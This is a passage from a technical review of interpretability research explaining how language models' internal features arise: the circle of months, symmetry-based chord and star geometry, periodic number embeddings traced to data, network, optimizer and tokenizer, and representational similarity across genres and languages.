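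This also explains why a linear probe can read the year from a curved arrangement. Adding up sine waves can approximate a straight line, and the coordinates provide those waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced points on a loop, the squared error of some linear probe falls at least as fast as $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of coordinates. For places on a two-dimensional map the rate is $1/\sqrt r$, so halving the error bound takes four times as many coordinates.

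The US states are too unevenly spaced for an exact formula, so Karkada and colleagues built a matrix in which the association between two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres. They then computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary gradually across the map, so neighbouring states have similar coordinates.

A different kind of structure in the counts produces linear analogies in word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model in which words have yes-or-no attributes, such as male or royal. Each attribute multiplies two words' chance of appearing together by $1+s$ if they match on it and by $1-s$ if they differ. Taking the logarithm turns these products into sums, so each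 attribute contributes its own term to the PMI table. Each term has a single eigenvector, which gives the attribute one direction. The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

### How well the predictions fit

Karkada and colleagues counted words up to 16 places apart in English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. For months and years, they used these counts to estimate how fast association fades, then compared the predicted curves with the word embeddings. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves matched, but the overall scale usually did not. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia's many articles about them give those years unusual associations. The 365 dates of the year, each treated as a single word, also followed the predicted curves.

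In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the fit for months, using a smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words. Replacing every association with the average for its interval preserved 87% of the variation in the table. The predicted coordinates had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual ones, compared with 0.35 when the months' labels were shuffled. In a perfectly symmetric table the two eigenvalues for the yearly wave would be equal, but they were 2.17 and 1.59, so the symmetry is only approximate. The word "may" appeared about six times as often as the other months, mostly as a verb, and the similarity was 0.90 until Storan and colleagues kept only the uses that looked like dates.

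The evidence from larger models is weaker, because Karkada and colleagues judged most of it by eye. In Gemma 2 2B, the months and years formed shapes like those predicted. For US states, they compared the leading predicted patterns with those in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a text encoder that gives a whole sentence one vector. Both models resembled the predictions, but in Gemma the tokenizer affected the geometry more than the states' locations did. They had to set aside Gemma's strongest pattern, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

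### Removing the direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the circle depends on months appearing near each other. For every pair of months they set $P_{ij}=P_iP_j$, which makes the entry in $M^{\star}$ zero. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, although they edited only the matrix and not the text. An exact factorisation would reproduce these zeros. But with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order, and the months' inner products closely matched the erased associations.

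The missing information comes from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many words at once, which here is the time of year $t$. Each word $i$ has a season $t_i$ when it is most common:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr),$$

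where $g$ is highest at zero and falls on either side. Averaging over the year gives a PMI that depends only on how far apart two words' seasons are. The interval rule, which the earlier derivation had to assume, now follows from the model, and it applies to all seasonal words.

The result is robust because many words are seasonal. The eigenvalue for the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the erased block always has just 144 entries, for pairs of months. With 1,200 seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the block's largest eigenvalue would be about 1% of the full matrix's, so erasing it would hardly change the leading eigenvectors. Korchinski and colleagues explain a similar result for analogies, which still work when all the word pairs involved are removed from the corpus.

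Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation by factorising a tiny matrix of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month-to-month entries set to zero. The months still formed a circle in the right order. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months lost this order. Choosing seasonal words by their association with the months could have favoured the result, but adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

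The experiment makes the data account harder to test, because if the circle survives the loss of one set of statistics, defenders of the account can always attribute the circle to the remaining statistics. A stricter test would remove the seasonal signal altogether, for example by replacing every month name in a corpus with a randomly chosen month. The text would keep its grammar, but "December" would be no more common near "ski" than near "beach". If a Transformer trained on this text still arranged the months in a circle, the data account would be wrong about months. Karkada and colleagues' experiment changed only the word embeddings, so it does not show what would happen in a Transformer.

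### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the theory from circles to other symmetries. A mathematical group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as moving every month forward by any number of places. Storan and colleagues prove that if a group's transformations leave the words' associations unchanged, the embeddings consist of the group's irreducible representations. These are the group's basic patterns, as sines and cosines are for the calendar.

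Storan and colleagues' first new example is music. Shifting every chord by the same number of semitones, or turning chords upside down so that major chords become minor, rearranges the 24 major and minor triads. These operations form a group in which the order of operations matters, because shifting and then inverting generally gives a different result from inverting and then shifting. Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the resulting table, using 19 free numbers instead of 300, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that percentage.

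The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one of major and one of minor chords. In the leading plane they follow the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory that puts C next to G and G next to D. The predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the chord embeddings, compared with 0.40 when the labels were shuffled. They also held for music left out of the fit. The symmetric version, fitted to 12 chorales, predicted the embeddings of the held-out chorales as well as the unrestricted table did when fitted to about 50.

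The same rings appeared in ChordBERT, a small Transformer trained to fill in missing chords, with a similarity of 0.91 to the predicted geometry. But Storan and colleagues calculated that prediction from ChordBERT's own activations and chose the layer where the pattern was especially clear. The similarity shows that the activations have the symmetry, but not that Bach's chord statistics predict them in detail.

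The second example is from astronomy. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models, when asked which objects are near each other in the sky, arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If association depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts this sphere and a series of finer patterns called spherical harmonics, the equivalent of faster waves. Storan and colleagues found both in Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. The similarity was 0.92 for the sphere and 0.73 for the next set of patterns, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. Five of the seven models they examined clearly showed the expected order of patterns, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not.

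It is less certain that Mistral's sphere comes from word counts. The sphere did not appear in the 17-million-word Wikipedia corpus, partly because star names such as Peacock and Mimosa have other meanings. Storan and colleagues found it in four observing guides, with a similarity of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects. They had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word associations correlated with positions in the sky, so some agreement was expected. Their simulations suggest that matching Mistral's sphere would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind, an amount that a large training corpus could plausibly contain. The models could also have learned positions from catalogues that list each star's coordinates.

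### What the argument assumes

The symmetry assumption is the easiest to check, and it holds reasonably well for months and chords. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words will lack this symmetry. We have no reason to expect it among the names of tools or emotions, for example, so the theory predicts no particular shape for them.

The derivation also assumes that training finds the eigenvectors of $M^{\star}$. Karkada and colleagues and Storan and colleagues both computed the eigenvectors directly instead of training their word embeddings with word2vec, relying on the earlier result that word2vec gives nearly the same result. The close fits therefore confirm that the counts are nearly symmetric, but they don't directly show that a trained network learns the circle.

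The simplest version of the theory also requires $M^{\star}$ to have no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that the vectors then follow a version of the matrix in which the negative eigenvalues have become positive. In their data, this version has the same kind of symmetry, so the vectors still form a circle. Its entries differ from those of $M^{\star}$, which explains why the predicted scale was usually wrong.

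The most important assumption concerns the objective. Word embeddings are also trained with a loss, which turns co-occurrence into closeness. A network trained on the same Wikipedia text to predict only the number of letters in each word would not be pushed to place December beside January. The result therefore shows what text statistics produce when the objective amounts to factorising a table of associations, so it reflects an interaction between data and objective.

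Defenders of the data account can reply that many objectives are of this kind. Word2vec is one, and so are the idealised contrastive learners that Huh and colleagues analysed, which also arrive at PMI. Next-token prediction may be another, but with a different table. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied a simplified model in which the architecture doesn't limit the vector each context can have. After very long training, the model's vectors approximately factorise a table that records only whether a word ever follows a context.

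If four words in a ten-word vocabulary can follow a context, each of the four gets an entry of 0.6 and each of the others gets $-0.4$, so the column sums to zero. A word that followed the context a thousand times has the same entry as one that followed it once. PMI depends on these frequencies, but here they have no effect, so the objective determines which statistics shape the geometry.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis's result requires at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B has far fewer, so neither table is certain to describe it. Karkada and colleagues rely instead on studies showing that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complicated patterns. If later training builds on that early geometry, a circle derived from those statistics could persist in a large model. This is plausible and consistent with the shapes in Gemma, but the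 derivation does not cover Transformers.

### Features that pair counts cannot explain

A table of word pairs omits much of what a language model has to represent. "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" contain the same pairs at the same distances, so the counts don't record who bit whom. Counts within a 16-word window also miss any connection between a name at the start of a letter and the signature at the end.

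Transformers, unlike word embeddings, can change a word's representation to suit the context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the names of the months, "May" was off the circle in every layer. When they put each name after "The month of the year is", the distortion faded over successive layers. The pair statistics predict the circle that "May" joins, but not how the network determines that "May" means the month.

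Some context-dependent geometry might still come from co-occurrence, if a model can compute the statistics within the prompt. Earlier work found that when a prompt lists the steps of a random walk on a grid, language models arrange their representations of the words for the grid's positions in a matching grid. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model counts which words appear together in the prompt and does something like factorising those counts. This hypothesis would require the architecture to carry out the counting.

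Features that represent the intermediate steps of a calculation are harder to predict from word statistics. The statistics can predict that August and February lie on opposite sides of a circle, but they do not explain why Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to find the month six months after August. A wave-like pattern also does not prove that pair counts caused it, because the periodic codes that models use for numbers also depend on the tokenizer and the optimizer.

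## How models represent numbers: one feature traced to data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated where the periodic codes for numbers come from. They trained Transformers on altered text and, in separate experiments, changed the network, the optimizer and the tokenizer. They measured the same features for numbers each time.

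Llama 3 and many other models give every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, and so its own embedding. The coordinates of these embeddings rise and fall in regular waves as the numbers increase. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported the waves and linked them to the way models add. Fu and colleagues' main finding is that a model can have these waves without a readable code for a number's last digit, and that the two have different causes.

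### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

The discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each frequency. For the embeddings $e(n)$ of $N$ consecutive numbers it is

$$F_\nu=N^{-1/2}\sum_{n<N}\bigl(\cos 2\pi\nu n-i\sin 2\pi\nu n\bigr)\,e(n),$$

where $i$ is the square root of $-1$ and $\nu$ is the number of cycles per step, so that the period is $1/\nu$. The power at that frequency is $\lVert F_\nu\rVert^2$. If a model gave all even numbers one vector and all odd numbers another, the only power apart from the constant average would be at period 2.

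In real models, the power has sharp spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues call this shared pattern spectral convergence. They found it in nine pretrained language models, four of which are not standard Transformers, and in the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same spikes appear without a model if we replace each number's embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in text.

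The counts are periodic because people prefer round numbers. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (2023), Woodin, Winter and colleagues examined 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are more frequent than others of similar size. One reason is that people can use "100" to mean 103 in ordinary speech, but not the reverse. In *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira used a search engine in 2004 to count the web pages containing each number up to 100,000, and found regular peaks at the round numbers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) lists twelve numbers that occur at least twice as often as each of their four nearest neighbours in a billion words of web text: 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 100.

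A peak at every tenth number is too sharp for a single smooth wave of period 10. Representing it also requires faster waves that fit a whole number of times into ten steps, including those of periods 5 and 2. Models can probably learn this pattern easily in their embeddings. The models that Fu and colleagues trained use the same matrix to read tokens and to score candidates for the next token, so the vector for a common number has to give that number a higher score on average.

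The periodic counts make agreement between models harder to interpret. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranks the frequencies in the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 frequencies at the top. This was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement, so the result partly reflects the choice of cutoff, although chance would not produce an overlap that large. The paper suggests that a close match could be evidence that architecture and optimisation cause the shared representation. But the models also learned from text with the same preference for round numbers, which could explain at least the strongest frequencies.

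OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that its embeddings hardly resemble waves, yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. The later survey didn't include it because hardware limits ruled out models above 30 billion parameters. The wave pattern is very common, but a model can do accurate arithmetic on small numbers without a clear version of it in its embeddings.

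### Why a spike does not make the last digit readable

A linear probe can read a number's last digit only if numbers such as 3, 13 and 23 lie close together and apart from the rest. Fu and colleagues call it geometric convergence when models share such an arrangement, either for last digits or for remainders after division by some other number $T$.

Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of the numbers with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. The variance between classes is

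$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)=\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2,$$

and the variance within classes, $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)$, is the average squared distance of a number's embedding from the mean of its own class. When $N$ is a multiple of $T$, the spectrum fixes the first of these exactly:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)=\frac{\Phi_T}{N},\qquad \Phi_T=\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\lVert F_{\ell/T}\rVert^2 .$$

Averaging the vectors for numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23, cancels every wave that does not repeat every ten steps. Only the power at period 10, and at faster waves that repeat a whole number of times in ten steps, can therefore separate the means of the last-digit classes. That power does not determine how widely the vectors in each class spread around their mean.

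Theorem 1 of Fu and colleagues shows that if $\Phi_T$ is zero, the class means coincide and no linear probe can beat chance. It also shows that, no matter how large the power is, there are embeddings on which every linear probe performs almost at chance.

The first part of the claim is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have the values $-1,-1,2$ and three odd numbers have $1,1,-2$. Both classes average zero, yet calling negative values "even" and positive values "odd" gets four of the six right. The claim does hold for probes that separate classes by their means.

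The proof of the second part uses embeddings that are single numbers on a line. Write $n=r+mT$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$ below $n$, and set

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm .$$

For the numbers 0 to 99 and $T=10$, $r$ is the last digit and $m$ the tens digit, so 47 lies at $7A+4B$. The mean of a class is $Ar+4.5B$. The term $4.5B$ is the same for every class, so it cancels from the differences between them. The variance between classes is $8.25A^2$, the variance within them is $8.25B^2$, and their ratio is $A^2/B^2$. The power $\Phi_{10}$ is $825A^2$ whatever the value of $B$. With $A=1$:

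| $B$ | Power $\Phi_{10}$ | Variance between classes ÷ variance within | Last digits a linear classifier can get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 825 | 10,000 | 100 of 100 |
| 5 | 825 | 0.04 | at most 19 of 100 |
| 10 | 825 | 0.01 | at most 19 of 100 |

When $B=0.01$, the numbers form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit. When $B=10$, the formula reduces to $e(n)=n$, a number line. A linear classifier can only divide a line into at most ten intervals and assign one digit to each. Any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit once, so the classifier is right about one time in ten, plus at most nine extra correct answers at the boundaries between intervals.

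The number line also shows that high power does not always produce a visible spike. It has a power of 825 at period 10 and its faster waves, but neighbouring frequencies have similar power, so a plot would show no peak. The case $B=5$ is more convincing because the power at period 10 is roughly three to five times that of its neighbours, and the last digits are still unreadable.

The counterexample works because both terms lie on the same line. If the last digit moved the embedding in one direction and the tens digit in another, a probe could read the first direction and ignore the second, however large $B$ was. Real embeddings have many directions, so only an experiment can show whether the last digit can be read from them.

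### Changing the text

Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using Llama 3's tokenizer. To study the text, they kept the Transformer and an optimizer called Muon fixed. They scored probes by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. The unaltered text gave 85.4% for last digits, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy.

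| Change to the training data | Kappa at period 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled at random | about 0 |

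The spikes hardly changed in any of these runs. In the last one, Fu and colleagues replaced every number token with one drawn at random, preserving only how common each number is. This destroyed all information about which numbers and words occur together, so token frequencies were enough to produce the spikes, which cannot depend on the kind of interval rule that explained the circle of months.

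The readable last digit requires more information. In the swapped text, numbers appeared in realistic sequences taken from other documents, so they no longer matched the surrounding words, and the score fell by 57 points. Words can indicate a last digit because, for instance, prices often end in 9 and estimates in 0. When the model could see the words but only one number at a time, it scored 45.0%. The words or the other numbers alone therefore produce part of the feature, and the model does best with both.

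Only the swapped and resampled runs altered the text. In the others, Fu and colleagues left every token in place but prevented the network from using text beyond a boundary. They treat this as a change to the data, since it is equivalent to training on very short documents. One could equally call it a change to how much text the network can use, as in the earlier example of the letters and recipes. The changes also overlap, because a boundary between two numbers both hides a number and shortens the context. We therefore can't tell from the table exactly how much each source contributes.

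Some remainders were much easier to read than others. On the unaltered text, kappa was 96.1% for division by 2, 63.5% for 5 and 34.9% for 4, and it was close to chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 can be low even if the model represents the last digit, which determines the remainder, because a linear probe would have to put 3 and 8 in one class and 4 and 9 in another. That is difficult if the digits of each pair lie far apart in the representation.

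### Changing the network and the optimizer

Fu and colleagues then trained other networks on the original text, including Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two recent designs that, like Mamba, work without attention. They also used two classical methods, word2vec and a PMI table with its negative entries set to zero.

| Model | Kappa at period 10 with Muon (%) | With AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
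| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | – | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | – | 39 |

Word2vec and the PMI table, which use neither of these optimizers, scored 29.3% and 27.1%, close to the Transformer's 28.8% on swapped text. Both still had clear spikes in their spectra, so the gap between spectrum and geometry also occurs outside neural language models. Attention isn't necessary for readable last digits, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 learn them without it.

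The LSTM failed completely, although its spectrum had larger spikes than the Transformer's. Its ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller along the direction that best separates the last digits. Its spectrum closely resembled the spectrum of the raw number counts, which suggests that it had learned little about numbers beyond how common they are.

Fu and colleagues argue that the cause is the architecture, not a lack of capacity, because a 4-layer LSTM did no better than a 12-layer one. This is weak evidence, since a smaller network's failure cannot show that the larger one was big enough. Excluding embeddings, the LSTM had 101 million parameters and the other networks had 185 to 189 million. All of them were trained on the same text, but they may not have predicted it equally well.

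Repairing the network gave better evidence. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, so that each layer added its output to the vector it received, kappa rose from chance to 85% for odd and even numbers and to 39% for last digits. The change adds almost no capacity. It also shows that recurrence was not the whole obstacle, so anyone simply comparing a Transformer with an LSTM would have blamed the wrong part of the design. It is unclear why residual connections help. The spread within classes was less lopsided in the repaired network, with the ratio of its largest to its smallest variance falling from 8,569 to 1,048, but this does not explain the improvement.

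The optimizer comparison covers the two main families used in practice. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveyed 28 leading language models and found that every one with a disclosed optimizer used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. AdamW sets a separate step size for each weight, while Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, with about equal strength in every direction.

These rules favour different solutions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) argues that Adam tends towards weight matrices whose largest entry is small, and Muon towards matrices that do not stretch any vector much. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), Muon learns all features at the same rate, while plain gradient descent learns them one by one, starting with the strongest. If last digits are a weak signal in text, this could explain why Muon helped the Transformer, although the comparison is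 with plain gradient descent rather than AdamW. It would not explain why Mamba-2 did better with AdamW.

Two details of the training make the optimizer result harder to interpret. Muon used a learning rate ten times that of AdamW, so the runs differed in more than the optimizer. And in the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, at the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs. The feature lies in those embeddings, so Muon must have affected it indirectly, by changing how the rest of the network used them. The 13-point gap for the Transformer is large, but the 3.4-point gap for Mamba-2 could be ordinary variation between seeds.

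### Addition and the way numbers are cut

Models can also develop readable last digits without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter Transformers from scratch on sums alone, using 3 billion tokens, two seeds and both optimizers. They computed the loss only on the answers.

In one task the numbers had up to nine digits, so the tokenizer split the longer ones into groups of three. Every run developed the same sharp spikes and almost perfect probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. In the other task, every number and answer was at most 999, so each was a single token, and the results varied from run to run. With Muon, spikes appeared at frequencies unrelated to these periods, and the probes stayed close to chance. With AdamW, one seed memorised the sums and later began to solve new ones quite suddenly, while the other never generalised.

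Carrying explains the difference. Take $123{,}456+700{,}800=824{,}256$. The last groups add up to $456+800=1256$, but the answer's last token can hold only three digits, so the model must output 256 and carry 1. The next group is $123+700+1=824$. Each group of the answer is thus

$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the corresponding groups of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. On this scale 999 is followed by 0, as on a clock with a thousand positions. The same vectors serve for reading numbers and for scoring answers, so the demand for clock arithmetic acts directly on the embeddings. The periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1000.

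Single-token sums never exceed 999, so the examples never include a number wrapping round. The examples fit ordinary addition, addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111 equally well, so which one the model learns depends on the seed and the optimizer.

However, the two tasks differ in more than their tokens. The model saw each of the roughly 500,000 single-token sums about a thousand times, while the supply of nine-digit sums is practically unlimited. Fu and colleagues removed this difference by training on six-digit sums with two tokenizers, one that cuts numbers into groups of three digits and one that treats most of them as single tokens. Only the three-digit tokenizer produced the spikes and the readable remainders. This is the clearest evidence that the tokenizer can determine whether the feature appears, although the other tokenizer also needs up to a million number tokens instead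 of a thousand, so the model sees far fewer examples of each.

The formula for $c_i$ assumes that digits are grouped from the right. If we group 1234 from the left, we get 123 and 4, and the last token no longer contains the hundreds, tens and units. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 made 25 errors on arithmetic problems when digits were grouped from the right and 425 when they were grouped from the left. These results aren't direct evidence about embeddings, but they are consistent with the view that aligned groups make the task simpler.

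To find out where the periods come from, Fu and colleagues changed the number base. With six-digit sums in base 10, probes perfectly recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they recovered remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. The periods therefore depend on the base used to write the numbers and are not fixed by the Transformer architecture.

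They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number is odd and leaves 3 when divided by 5, its last decimal digit must be 3, so a model can add modulo 10 by solving two smaller problems, modulo 2 and modulo 5. Fifteen splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 is $2\times2\times2\times2$ and can't be split into smaller factors that have no common divisor. However, a code for parity should still help somewhat in base 16, because the last digits of two numbers determine whether their sum is odd or even. Tests in base 9 or 12 would help, since if the explanation is right, models should fail in base 9 and succeed in base 12.

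Decimal notation also does not explain all the remainders that larger models learn. Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and all scored above 98% on remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 3, which decimal notation does not favour, scores were at chance in GPT-2 but almost perfect in Mamba-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-V3 reached 84.4% for division by 7. Larger models or those trained on better data may learn remainders for other reasons, but we cannot identify those reasons from these comparisons of public models.

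### Whether models use the remainders

A model's answer may not depend on the last digit even when that digit is readable inside the model. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested several recent models on prompts with a count as the answer. Waves of period 10 were readable late in every model. Rotating them to shift the count by 1 to 9 changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the expected number. Random rotations had as much effect. Changing the digit code did have an effect in one model, Google's Gemma 4 26B.

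Other interventions suggest that the quality of number embeddings matters for arithmetic. Kadlčík and colleagues found four numbers that their wave-based probe misread in a small Llama 3 model: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted these four embeddings to fit the general pattern, the error rate on additions involving the numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The sample is small, and the adjustment changed the whole vector, not just how it represents the last digit.

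Fu and colleagues compared how quickly two of their pretrained Transformers learned long addition. The model trained on normal text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly resampled numbers. Last digits were readable only in the faster model, but it had also learned other things about numbers from text, such as their approximate size, so we can't attribute its advantage to the last digits alone.

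### Interaction, and the limits of one feature

How much each of the four candidate causes contributes to readable last digits depends on how they are combined. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised the score by 13.3 points for the Transformer and 8.1 for Gated DeltaNet, but lowered it by 3.4 for Mamba-2. Mamba-2 learned the feature best with AdamW and the Transformer did with Muon, so a researcher who used only one optimizer would reach a conclusion that depended on that choice. Even if the small drop for Mamba-2 is seed noise, the optimizer's effect varies greatly between architectures.

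There may be other interactions that these experiments could not detect. Fu and colleagues altered the text only for the Transformer trained with Muon, so we do not know whether swapping numbers would hurt Mamba-2 as badly. The experiments also did not isolate the effect of the objective, because all the neural language models were trained to predict the next token. Word2vec has a different loss, but it also differs from a Transformer in almost every other way.

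Even for the same thousand tokens, the explanation depends on what we count as the feature. Token frequencies are enough to produce the spectral spikes in every network tested. A probe can read the last digit only if a suitable network is trained on informative text, or if the training data includes sums that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. A study that looked only at spectra would therefore have supported data as the explanation, while comparing only the probe scores of the Transformer and the LSTM would have supported architecture.

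Findings about numbers also apply only partly to other features, because numbers have a written base and their frequencies repeat every ten steps. Month names have no base, and the seasonal words around them explain their circle instead. Fu and colleagues leave open whether weekdays and months show the same gap between a visible wave and a readable class. A Fourier spectrum is not defined for features with no natural order, such as the language of a text or the sender of a letter, so finding their cause requires separate experiments.

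## Models trained on different texts and different languages

Fu and colleagues altered the numbers in one English corpus and left most of the text alone. Other researchers have replaced the whole corpus. If two models learn the same feature from different texts, the data may still be the cause, because both texts may share the statistics that produce the feature.

The texts used to train two models can differ slightly or substantially. Two halves of the same web crawl contain different sentences but almost the same grammar, topics and word frequencies. Only rare facts and phrases are likely to appear in just one half. Two genres, such as plays and children's stories, share a language and most of its common words, but differ in style, subject matter and which words appear together.

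Two languages can share almost no words and still have much in common. Word frequencies in both roughly follow Zipf's law, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. Both have ways of marking who did what to whom, and both describe the same world. French writers mention "ski" near "décembre" and "plage" near "août", so the explanation of the English circle of months predicts a circle in French too. Australian English should also produce one. December goes with beaches there, but shifting every seasonal association by six months leaves the same months next to each other.

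A feature that appears in models trained on different languages therefore does not depend on particular words or spellings, but it may still depend on the data. A stricter test is to remove one specific regularity from the training text.

### Separate samples and different genres

In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2026) varied how much training data two models shared. In the 2025 version, they cut a corpus into 80 equal blocks and used these to build two training sets of constant size that shared anywhere from none to all of their text. They then trained a small GPT-style Transformer on each set and compared the two models using CKA.

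For pairs of models trained on Shakespeare, a line fitted to the scores rose from 0.80 when the two shared no training text to 0.87 when they shared all of it. The same pairs scored 0.78 to 0.85 on Wikipedia articles, which neither model had seen in training. Pairs trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in very simple English, scored about 0.97 at every level of overlap. The stories are so formulaic that any large sample probably has nearly the same statistics.

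Most of the measured similarity therefore did not require the models to be trained on the same sentences. It is less clear how much came from learning. A version of CKA that corrects for having too few inputs gave nearly the same scores, so a shortage of inputs does not explain the similarity. But the 2025 version of the paper reports no score for untrained networks, and untrained Transformers reached 0.864 in Usama and Chang's tests, which used different prompts.

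How similar two models appear also depends on the measure. When the Shakespeare models were given text from TinyStories, their CKA was about 0.8, but only about 10 to 15% of each input's nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Their representations had a similar overall arrangement but mostly differed in which inputs were closest together.

In a second experiment, each training set combined up to three corpora from a list including Shakespeare, TinyStories, Wikipedia, textbooks and computer code. Models trained on different genres behaved very differently. Given the words "Do you not hear", a model trained on the stories continued with a boy who ignores a dangerous noise, while one trained on Shakespeare produced a stage direction and a speech for Hamlet. On corpora outside both models' training sets, the fitted CKA rose from 0.58 when the training sets shared no corpora to 1.00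 when they shared all of them.

This rise of 0.42 is much larger than the 0.07 for samples of Shakespeare, which suggests that genre matters more than the particular sentences. But the score of 1.00 is suspiciously high. Li and colleagues used six seeds for text but did not state whether the two models in a pair started from the same random weights. If they did, the models with identical data would have been almost copies of each other, and 1.00 would not show how similar two models are when only their seeds differ.

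Every language model in this second experiment had the same task, predicting the next token, although Li and colleagues call it a test of "task overlap". Only the corpus changed, so the experiment did not test the effect of the training objective. Their image experiment did change the task, using pairs of networks trained on the same pictures, each showing a coloured shape and a digit. The fitted CKA was 0.01 when one network had to name the shape and the other the digit, and 0.65 when both had to name the shape, digit and colour. Changing the labels made a large difference with the data held fixed, though the number of possible labels also rose from about ten to 800.

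The 2026 version draws a more cautious conclusion about text. It reports clear evidence that overlap and similarity correlate in classification, and "weaker trends in language generation experiments".

Smith, Reddy and Schwab, in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data or the subset of data used. The models' next-token probabilities differed but became more alike during training. This fits the view that training on separate samples of one distribution produces similar models, although the result concerns the models' outputs, not their features.

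### An English model and a Chinese model

CKA cannot show whether models trained on different languages use the same circuit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined this directly in *The Same But Different*, using sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They translated the sentences and names into Chinese and had native speakers check the translations.

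Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small solves the English version. The circuit consists mainly of attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move information between positions independently. It works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "Susan" has appeared before. They include duplicate token heads, which look back to an earlier copy of the same word, and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it.
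2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Susan) stop later heads from attending to either "Susan".
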